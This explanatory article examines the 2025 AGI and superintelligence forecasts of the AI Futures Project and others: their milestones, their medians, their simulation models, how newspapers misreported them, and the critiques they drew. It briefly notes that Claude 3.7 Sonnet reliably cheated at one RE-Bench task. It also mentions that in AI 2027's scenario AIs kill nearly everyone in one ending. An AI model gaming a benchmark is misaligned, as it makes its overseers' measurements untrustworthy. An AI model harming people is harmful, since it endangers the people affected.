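# When forecasting researchers expected AGI and superintelligence: the median estimates of 2025 and why they differ

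## What do "AGI", "superintelligence" and "median" mean in these forecasts?

People define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many ways; here it means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of those tasks. Some of the most prominent forecasts made in 2025 for both came from the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit.

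On April 3, 2025 the project released its first major work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), along with the forecasts behind it. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates first its programming and then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. The project's two main forecasters had later median dates for AGI than the title suggests, 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland.

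Kokotajlo, who directs the project, did governance research at OpenAI until mid-2024. He is known as a forecaster largely for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It predicted sweeping American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, but his co-author Scott Alexander conceded in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that this had not happened by 2025. Lifland ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard in 2025 and now ranks second. Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the project's timelines forecast with Lifland, works on evaluations and forecasting at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Brendan Halstead, a researcher at the project, is a lead author of its later model.

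FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied outside estimates. Its two co-founders, Dan Schwarz and Lawrence Phillips, came from the forecasting platform Metaculus. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz explained why his team expected superhuman coding later than Lifland or Jurkovic did.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters do not make their estimates independently of one another. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and said his main reason was an argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

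### The milestones

The term AGI is too vague to forecast with, and the AI Futures Project has mostly replaced it with narrower milestones. Their order follows a theory that AI will first take over the programming at an AI company, then the rest of the research, and then improve itself until it surpasses people at everything else. The threshold below for the superhuman coder comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025), and the others come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025).

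| Milestone | What the AI can do | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Any coding task of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply | On 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace the company's whole coding staff | On 5% of the computing power, AIs without human coders keep the project going as fast as human coders without AIs would |
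| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Automate AI research fully | On 1% of the computing power, its research taste equals that of a staff on which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher; it also qualifies as an AC |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Far surpass the best human researcher | It stands twice as far above the best researcher as the best stands above the median |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
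| Superintelligence (ASI) | Far surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those same jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

To have a superhuman coder, a company with 100 research engineers must be able to run 3,000 AI agents on a twentieth of its computing power, each finishing its tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Ignoring coordination problems, that equals the output of 90,000 excellent programmers. This is a very high bar, and much of the difficulty is in making the agents fast and able to run on little computing power, rather than in getting AI to program.

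The automated coder, the headline milestone since December 2025, has no such multipliers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) described it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Neither coding milestone requires what the project calls research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The superhuman AI researcher is the first milestone that requires it.

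The definition of a superhuman AI researcher also became easier to meet. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) required the AI to match the best human researcher while working 30 times as fast and in 30 times as many copies. The December definition dropped both multipliers. A forecast from April 2025 is therefore for a harder milestone than one from December, so if the December date is later, the real delay is larger than the difference between the two dates.

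"Twice as far" needs a scale. In April 2025 the scale was doublings in the value of a researcher's labor. If a company's best researcher is worth four times its median one (two doublings), a superintelligent researcher must stand four doublings above the best, and so be worth 64 median researchers. In December the project switched to standard deviations. Write *s* for the number of standard deviations above the median researcher, and the condition is:

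*s*(SIAR) − *s*(best) = 2 × [*s*(best) − *s*(median)]

Since *s*(median) is zero, *s*(SIAR) is three times *s*(best). If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the superintelligent one is nine above it. No human population is large enough to contain such a person, so the definition relies on imagining unlimited draws from parallel Earths.

The thresholds make the milestones precise, but some of them still can't be checked. A company could find out whether it has an automated coder, at some cost, by taking its programmers off the job, but nobody can put a future system into the economy of 2025 and count the jobs it automates. The project also describes the way its model converts research skill into general skill as very rough, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on what follows the automation of coding than on when that automation will happen.

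In April 2025 the published list did not include TED-AI, and Lifland got his AGI median by adding a year to his median for the superhuman coder. The dates at the coding end of the table should be taken more literally than those at the other end.

### Time horizon

To estimate when AI will reach the coding milestones, forecasters need a measure of present ability that they can extrapolate, and the main one has been METR's *time horizon*. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing the same tasks. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI may need far less time. Its 50% horizon is longer because it only has to succeed half the time. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland and colleagues started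 from that figure.

The time horizon is hard to interpret. Kokotajlo has pointed out that the people who did METR's longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the short ones. He also does not know which horizon would amount to full automation of coding; it could be a month at 80% reliability, or a hundred years. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says the concept is probably too poorly defined to settle how the growth of horizons will change over time, yet changing that one parameter can move the project's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

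### Median, mode, mean and interval

A forecaster who does not know when something will happen spreads probability over many dates. The median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have happened. The modal year is the most likely year. The mean is the average of the dates, weighted by their probabilities. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on each side.

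The median, mode and mean differ in AI forecasts, unlike in a symmetrical bell curve, because the distribution has a short left side and a long right tail. It has this shape because a milestone that nobody has reached cannot arrive earlier than today, while obstacles can delay it for decades.

One of Lifland's estimates from April 2025 shows how much the median, mean and peak of one forecast can differ. He estimated how long it would take, at the 2024 rate of progress, to make a capable coding AI fast and cheap enough to count as superhuman. His median was 6.9 months, with an 80% interval from 1 to 48 months. He used a lognormal distribution, a bell curve in the logarithm of the time, so taking less than a seventh of the median time is as likely as taking more than seven times the median. A lognormal curve with those bounds peaks at about three weeks and has a mean of about 22 months.

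The "2027" in *AI 2027* is a mode, the single most likely year, rather than a median. Alexander said at publication that Kokotajlo's median had shifted to 2028 while the team was writing, and that they kept 2027 partly because it was still his mode and partly because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events move faster in it than in about four-fifths of the futures the team could imagine.

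Around the turn of 2026, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers compared the old modal year with a later model output based on medians. They therefore overstated how far the forecasters had pushed back their dates, as the AI Futures Project complained. Several also mistook Lifland's parameters for Kokotajlo's views.

At the end of December 2025, Lifland's forecast for the automated coder had a 10th percentile of 2027.5, a median of 2032.5 (the middle of 2032) and a 90th percentile of 2085. He gave a 40% probability to the five years before the median, or about 8% a year. He spread the next 40% over more than half a century, at an average of less than 1% a year.

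Another forecaster could give the same median with an interval from 2030 to 2036. That forecaster would see almost no chance of an automated coder arriving by mid-2027 or after 2085, while Lifland gave each a one in ten chance. Lifland's mean cannot be earlier than about 2035, the value it would take if every date were as early as his three percentiles allow. If he gives any probability to the milestone never arriving, he has no finite mean, which is a good reason for forecasters to report medians.

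A median can also stay the same while the rest of the forecast changes. That same week Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, to roughly a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. Conversely, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August 2026 Lifland's median for the automated coder had moved two and a half years earlier, to January 2030, while his 10th percentile, June 2027, had barely changed. The early tail may well matter more than the median to anyone deciding how soon to prepare.

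### From the model to the forecast

Lifland reached his median of 2032.5 by adjusting the output of a Monte Carlo simulation. In this kind of simulation, a computer draws a value for each uncertain parameter from a range the forecaster has chosen, calculates a date, and repeats this until the dates form a distribution. With Lifland's parameters, the median was late 2030 and the 90th percentile was 2062. He moved both later, chiefly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The result is his all-things-considered forecast.

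He had done the same in April 2025, when one version of the model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder and he settled on 2030. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate. In January 2026, however, his own median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than his model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

A forecaster can also set every parameter to its median and run the model once. This quicker calculation is useful for showing how the model works, and the project's website displayed such a run by default, but its date may differ from the median of the simulation. One reason is that uncertain delays can have long right tails. When a forecaster adds up several such delays, the median of the total usually exceeds the sum of the medians, because one very long delay can outweigh several short ones.

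Another reason is that some parameters are a choice between distinct possibilities, and a single run can use only one. In one of the April 2025 models, the run with median parameters gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder if each doubling of the time horizon came faster than the last, and September 2028 if the doublings kept a steady pace. Lifland gave each possibility a 45% chance.

### What the forecasts assume

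All these dates are conditional. In April 2025, Lifland and colleagues assumed there would be no large catastrophes such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no significant supply chain disruption, and no slowdown imposed by governments or the AI companies themselves.

The condition then became unclear. Supplementary material to the later model implied that the forecasters had allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. In that post, published in August 2026, they settled on a single condition, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. For earlier forecasts under the later model, readers cannot be sure what each median was conditional on, and some of the gap between two forecasters may come only from different assumptions about slowdowns.

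The condition matters more as the dates approach. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development, and in the same post urged the industry to pause. If the industry does pause, the milestone will come later than their date without proving the forecast wrong.

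## What medians did forecasting researchers publish in 2025?

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his AGI median from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland moved his from 2031 to January 2035. The table below lists these medians with others that forecasting researchers gave during the year. The AGI dates come from a history that Lifland compiled from old posts and forecasts in January 2026 for the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues published the dates for the superhuman coder with the scenario. Ryan Greenblatt's figures come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), published by Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where he is a researcher.

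| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median (80% interval, where given) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 |
| January 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | Start of 2033 |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
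| April 2025 | Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| April 2025 | FutureSearch, three forecasters | Superhuman coder | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | End of 2029 |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | After the start of 2033 (45% by then) |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | About 2030 |
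| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | January 2035 |

These dates are for three different events, so the forecasters shouldn't be ranked by year alone. In April 2025 Jurkovic and Kokotajlo both had a median of 2028, but Jurkovic's was for the superhuman coder and Kokotajlo's was for AGI. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was early 2028, close to Jurkovic's. Lifland's own median for that milestone was about two years later than theirs, and FutureSearch's was three years after Lifland's.

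Lifland's two April dates are a single forecast, since the second is the first plus a year. Any error in the first carries over to the second.

The dates for AGI don't all refer to exactly the same event. For April 2025, Lifland's history relies on a sentence in which Scott Alexander gave Kokotajlo's median for "the intelligence explosion". An entry from November 2023 is for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs, and one from November 2020 is for a "point of no return". Kokotajlo expects AI to improve so fast that these events may be only months apart in his forecasts, so mixing them probably distorts the record only a little. But a change of a few months is weak evidence that his forecast changed.

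The forecasters were very uncertain. Jurkovic's 80% interval covers 14 years, and the other two cover more than 20. Each of the three medians for the superhuman coder lies well inside both of the other intervals. The intervals' early ends are also only a year apart, although the medians are five years apart. So Jurkovic and FutureSearch almost agreed about how soon a superhuman coder might arrive, but disagreed much more about how long it might take if it didn't arrive soon. The late ends are rough. Four days after publication, Lifland and colleagues changed Lifland's from 2050 to "after 2050".

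Greenblatt did not give a median in August, but it can be estimated from his other figures. At the start of 2025, he thought there was a 25% chance of AI that could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August, after the release of GPT-5, he lowered these to about 15% and 45%. If his probability kept rising after the start of 2033 at the average rate between those two dates, it would reach 50% in late 2033. That is less than a year later than his earlier median, even though his probability for the start of 2029 fell by two-fifths.

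That month Kokotajlo wrote that he broadly agreed with Greenblatt, but that his own median was around the end of 2029. They disagreed more than this suggests because, assuming the same even spread, Greenblatt gave only about a 22% chance that AI research would be fully automated by then, and the AI Futures Project places that milestone before AGI. Greenblatt's dates look closer to Lifland's than to Kokotajlo's.

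Only a range is available for the other three members of the *AI 2027* team, Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. At the launch, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that their medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

### The gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland

Lifland treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year. The figures below follow this convention and use each forecaster's latest estimate at each date to show how the gap between their AGI medians changed.

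| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | 8 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 2032 | 4 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| July 2025 | 2028 | 2033 | 5 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | 3.5 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 |

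*AI 2027* appeared when its two main forecasters' medians were closer together than at any other date in the table, mostly because Lifland's had moved earlier. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he deliberately discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety because he thought those fields attract people who expect AGI soon. In mid-2024 he moved from 2038 to 2035. He doesn't remember exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending a lot of time around people with earlier dates. He had stronger reasons for his next changes. Early versions of the forecasting model gave earlier dates than he had expected, and AI systems did better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

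After April the gap varied between three and five years. Most of that movement means little, because the two men revised their forecasts in different months. Lifland's July revision widened the gap by two years, and Kokotajlo's August revision reversed most of that increase. A median given only as a year is also imprecise by up to six months in either direction, so the gap between two such medians can be off by almost a year.

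In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median was a little over three years away and Lifland's a little over six. In January 2026 they were about five and nine years away. Both had changed their dates by years, but Lifland still expected to wait nearly twice as long as Kokotajlo. Their disagreement evidently persisted through a year of shared evidence and a new model they built together.

### Why the authors chose 2027

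None of *AI 2027*'s authors had a median of 2027 when it was published. The date was left over from the first draft, which Lifland wrote in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, whose median was then 2027 and had been since December 2022. Lifland explained Kokotajlo's reasoning in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast. Kokotajlo believed that AI was already very good at most things other than long, multi-step tasks, and that companies had not yet done much training on those. He also knew of no benchmark that would still be unsolved after 2027 if its trend continued.

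Kokotajlo changed his median in February 2025, less than two months before publication. The team had already spent over a year on the scenario and left it unchanged. Lifland told AXRP that the computing figures would have been fairly easy to adjust, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work.

This explains why the date was not 2028, but Lifland's median was 2031, so a compromise between the authors would have been later than 2028. They did not seek one because, according to Lifland, the scenario was ultimately supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, and it seemed better to give one person the final say than to write by committee. The other authors could accept 2027 because they thought it was one of the most likely years.

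One critic complained that AI 2027's authors did not believe their own title, because they had published medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for the superhuman coder. By those estimates, the critic argued, events would probably discredit the warning just before people needed it. Lifland replied that the 2028 and 2033 medians belonged to Jurkovic and FutureSearch, who did not write the scenario. He said all the authors had a modal year of roughly 2027 for the superhuman coder and gave at least a 20% chance of its arriving by then, with Kokotajlo giving nearly 50%. Lifland also admitted that the main reason for the date was the effort of rewriting, and that perhaps they should have made the story longer.

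After the revisions, another reader asked why the authors, with medians of 2028 and 2031, hadn't picked 2029 or 2030, and called the use of the most likely year "a bit disingenuous". Lifland answered that he saw nothing wrong with any date between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles, provided the authors were open about it. He added that it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's.

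A third participant offered a better defense than the one about rewriting. Someone who plans a project step by step may count four months of work and still expect it to take six, because something unforeseen usually goes wrong. People who write a detailed scenario can likewise include the obstacles they foresee, but they can hardly include a delay they haven't thought of, so events in the scenario will tend to happen sooner than in their median forecast. This is a good reason to expect a gap between a scenario and a forecast, and also to keep the year out of the title, since most people will take a year in a title as the forecast.

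By Lifland's own test, the weak point is openness. Alexander explained the choice on his blog on launch day, and the medians for the superhuman coder were in a supplement, so anyone who read only the main text could easily have missed both. On November 22, 2025, more than seven months after the scenario came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo has since said that, of the three titles he liked best at the time, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been an improvement.

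### How newspapers overstated the change

The confusion persisted despite the note. In January 2026 several newspapers reported on the project's new model, published at the end of December. In a typical report, TechCentral.ie said that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", which pushed their forecast for superintelligence back to 2034.

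Kokotajlo's AGI median moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, although a reader would conclude that he had added six or seven years to his forecast for superintelligence. Lifland's AGI median moved by about three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035. The April figures give only the year, so each AGI shift could be half a year larger or smaller.

Two substitutions account for most of the exaggeration. The first was to measure from the scenario's modal year, 2027, instead of from each forecaster's median. This adds about one year to Kokotajlo's apparent delay, since his median was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and four years to Lifland's. A newspaper that compared 2027 with Lifland's later median of January 2035 would report a delay of seven and a half years, but more than half of that gap already existed when the scenario was published.

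In the second substitution, newspapers mistook Lifland's numbers, which the model's website displayed by default, for Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Project says the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* did this. The *Washington Post* also compared Kokotajlo's old modal year with the new medians he had given in a tweet. Because both figures were his, that comparison was off by only about a year.

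A third mismatch had the opposite effect, making the delay look shorter. The scenario's 2027 date was for a superhuman coder, while the new date was for an automated coder, an easier milestone. Kokotajlo's estimate went from early 2028 for a superhuman coder to late 2029 for an automated coder, and Lifland's went from 2030 to 2032. The real delay was therefore longer than these differences of roughly two years, so the newspapers' figure of three years or more for coding was less wrong than their figure for superintelligence.

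Some of the coverage also got the scenario wrong. An *Inc* headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but in *AI 2027* the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

The AI Futures Project wrote to the publications. Its members reported that only one replied, and that it denied anything was wrong with its article. They accepted part of the blame because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and they changed the website to display Kokotajlo's parameters by default.

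However, the newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's timeline had lengthened. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which carried the *Guardian*'s report, opened by saying that he now thought autonomous coding would take longer than he had first predicted. He had said much the same in November. In the nine months after he published the scenario, his AGI median moved back by more than 27 months, so by his estimate AGI was further away in January 2026 than it had been at publication.

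The size of the change also depends on the starting point, which is usually the publication of *AI 2027* in April. From then until January, Lifland's median moved a year further than Kokotajlo's. Over the whole of 2025, Kokotajlo's moved further, shifting three and a half years later from 2027, while Lifland's shifted two and a half years later from 2032. The comparisons differ because, when *AI 2027* was published, Lifland's median was the earliest he had ever given, and Kokotajlo had just moved his later for the first time.

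The reported delay was also soon out of date. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in their first quarterly update that, by April 2026, both forecasters had shifted their AGI medians to dates about a year and a half sooner. For Kokotajlo, this reversed more than half of the change that newspapers had covered three months before.

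## How were the April 2025 estimates calculated?

The published medians for the superhuman coder come from two simulations and a final adjustment by judgment. Lifland and colleagues released the code for both simulations. The simpler one extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI can do tasks as long as those a superhuman coder would have to do. The other starts when AI masters a research engineering benchmark and adds the time it might take to progress from there to real work at an AI company. Lifland gave the second considerably more weight because he thought it useful to estimate the differences between benchmarks and real work explicitly.

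The scenario's dates did not come from these simulations. Lifland told AXRP that the team did the timelines forecast fairly late, mainly as an explanation of their reasoning. The calculations are therefore better read as a check on whether explicit assumptions could produce dates the team already found plausible.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The first simulation starts from the 15-minute horizon of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and doubles it until it is long enough. Lifland and Jurkovic both used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. METR had found a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 but 3.5 months from 2024 onward. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks, the doubling time was 2.5 months. The forecasters considered the longer trend more robust because the recent one rested on few models, but they gave the recent one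 enough weight to put their median well below 7 months.

The forecasters disagreed about how long the horizon must become. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time, or about 250 hours. He noted that the people METR had timed would have a horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure, because people also fail at long tasks. AI might therefore outperform these people on many coding tasks long before its horizon reached several months.

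Lifland's median was 10 years of working time, or 20,000 hours. He thought an AI that could fairly consistently do six-month tasks in a real job could probably automate large coding projects. But METR's tasks come with better feedback than real work, and the people who did them were often new to the code. On problems from METR's own codebase, such newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. A six-month task on METR's scale would therefore be much easier than a six-month task in a real job, so Lifland raised the requirement twentyfold. He was very unsure of the result, and his 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

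Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or about 10 doublings. Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours is an 80,000-fold increase, or about 16.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the first increase takes 45 months and the second takes 73.

The doublings may not stay steady, however. Lifland gave a 45% chance that they would, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. If each doubling takes 10% less time, the time for *n* doublings is:

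*T*(*n*) = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The table gives the waiting time for each forecaster's median requirement under each assumption.

| Assumption about the doublings | Jurkovic: 1.5 work-months (10 doublings) | Lifland: 10 work-years (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |
| All take 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
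| Each takes 10% more time | 71 months | 168 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but if the doublings speed up, AI needs only eight more months to meet it. This is because 0.9ⁿ approaches zero as *n* grows, so the total time approaches 45 months and never exceeds it. At a steady pace, only ten doublings would fit into 45 months. With the speedup, there is no limit to how many fit, and the horizon becomes infinite by about the end of 2028.

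The forecasters then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. This was less than the 6.9 months in the other simulation because AI was already faster and cheaper than people on METR's tasks. They also subtracted 1.2 months because companies have better models than the ones they have released. With Lifland's medians, this gives about 40 months if the doublings speed up and 76 if they stay steady.

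### How AI shortens the wait

Those are months of progress at the 2024 rate. In both simulations, AI speeds up the research that improves it, so each calendar month brings more than a month of progress. Lifland's median estimate was that algorithmic research would be 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. Both started from about 1.1 times.

The speedup applies only to algorithmic research. The forecasters attributed half of AI progress in 2024 to growth in computing power, which they treated as unaffected. When algorithmic research goes 8.5 times as fast, overall progress is (8.5 + 1) / 2, or 4.75, times as fast. The program simulates one day at a time, adds that day's progress to the total, and raises the speedup as the total grows.

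With Lifland's medians, this shortens the 40 months of progress needed if the doublings speed up to about 21 calendar months, and the 76 months needed if they stay steady to about 40. Counting from April 2025, the superhuman coder would arrive around the end of 2026 in the first case and in the summer of 2028 in the second.

The full simulation repeats this calculation thousands of times, drawing the doubling time and the required horizon at random but keeping the 15-minute starting point and the 10% rate fixed. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2033.

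### Benchmarks and gaps

The second simulation starts from RE-Bench, whose AI research tasks include making code run faster and fine-tuning a small language model. The forecasters used five of its seven tasks, dropping one because AI could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

People who worked on these tasks for eight hours had a median score of 0.66. The best AI scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the highest score. The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts. They thought the best human expert would average roughly that score.

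To estimate when AI would reach a score of 1.5, the forecasters fitted a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape and levels off at a ceiling. They set the ceiling at about 2.0 by judgment, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. But the simulation uses dates the forecasters chose themselves after looking at the curve. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

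An AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job. The forecasters defined a series of milestones between those two levels of ability. Each milestone includes everything before it, so AI has to reach them in order and the times between them can be added together. These are Lifland's estimates of those times, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

| Gap | What the AI must newly be able to do | Median (80% interval) |
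|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, changing up to 10,000 lines of code | 18 (2 to 144) |
| Engineering complexity | The same in files totaling up to 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5 to 18) |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that interact | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) |
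| Specialization | Do the actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) |
| Cost and speed | Run as 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1 to 48) |
| Other | Anything the forecasters had overlooked | 5.5 (1 to 30) |

Lifland estimated the first gap with a shorter version of the time-horizon calculation. He thought an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of about 2.5 hours, measured against top experts. The first milestone requires around 90 hours, about five doublings more. He expected each doubling to take three months, partly because the trend might have sped up by then. The gap is about 15 months when calculated by hand and 18 in the simulation.

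The other estimates were based on much less data. For feedback loops, Lifland began with how far AI's RE-Bench score would fall if it could no longer make many attempts and keep the best, and guessed that recovering the loss would take 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work gives even less feedback, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that could do massive coding projects would already have solved most of the problem. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, and accepted the result of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right.

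The simulation draws a size for each gap from a lognormal distribution, except for the time-horizon gap, which it calculates. The forecasters gave the draws a correlation of 0.7 because they expected the gaps to be easy or hard together. Without the correlation, large gaps would often cancel out small ones, and the total would vary less. They also assumed that if there was no superhuman coder by 2029, computing power would grow half as fast from then on, because companies could hardly keep raising their spending at the same rate. They made a similar assumption about the number of human researchers. These assumptions make the later dates in the distribution even later.

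Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months, which AI speedups reduce to about 22. The median of his interval for RE-Bench saturation is around the end of 2026, so adding the 22 months gives the fall of 2028. The full simulation gave a median of December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to after 2050.

### From the simulations to the published medians

FutureSearch's estimate was not fully independent of the others. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained their models to its forecasters at a meeting in Berkeley, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). The forecasters then studied the models and adapted them. They adopted only the benchmarks-and-gaps model and used the same dates for RE-Bench saturation as Lifland, so they differed from him mainly on the gaps. Their medians for the gaps add up to 75 months, compared with 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic.

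Schwarz counted five people in the effort, including himself, but the published median combines forecasts from three people and the gap estimates combine forecasts from two. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) listed disagreements with the AI Futures Project and added that its forecasters also disagreed among themselves.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks-and-gaps | Final median |
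|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | August 2027 | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | Not used | January 2032 | November 2033 |

Everyone's final median was later than the median from their simulations. Lifland thought the factors missing from the models were more likely to delay a superhuman coder than to hasten it. Schwarz's team thought governments might intervene, a company might suffer a setback such as losing a lawsuit, and the companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority. Schwarz described the adjustment as about a year, although the two medians he gave are 22 months apart.

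The forecast's stated conditions exclude government slowdowns, but possible government intervention was one of FutureSearch's main reasons for choosing a later date. Some of the three-year gap between its final median and Lifland's may therefore come from different assumptions about government intervention rather than different views of the technology.

### titotal's critique

The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 from the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The forecasters replied briefly that month and at length in December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

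titotal's main target was the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time. Because the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months wherever it starts, an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if the job required a horizon of a trillion years. Lifland's medians show the same thing. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady pace. With shrinking doublings they add eight months.

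The authors accepted the mathematics but said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In their view, doublings get easier because the AI becomes more capable, so a much weaker AI should start much earlier on the same curve. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling.

This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but the result still depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 10%, Lifland's 16.3 doublings take 37 months. They would take 51 months at 5% and 28 months at 15%. In April the forecasters treated the 10% figure as certain and gave little reason for choosing it.

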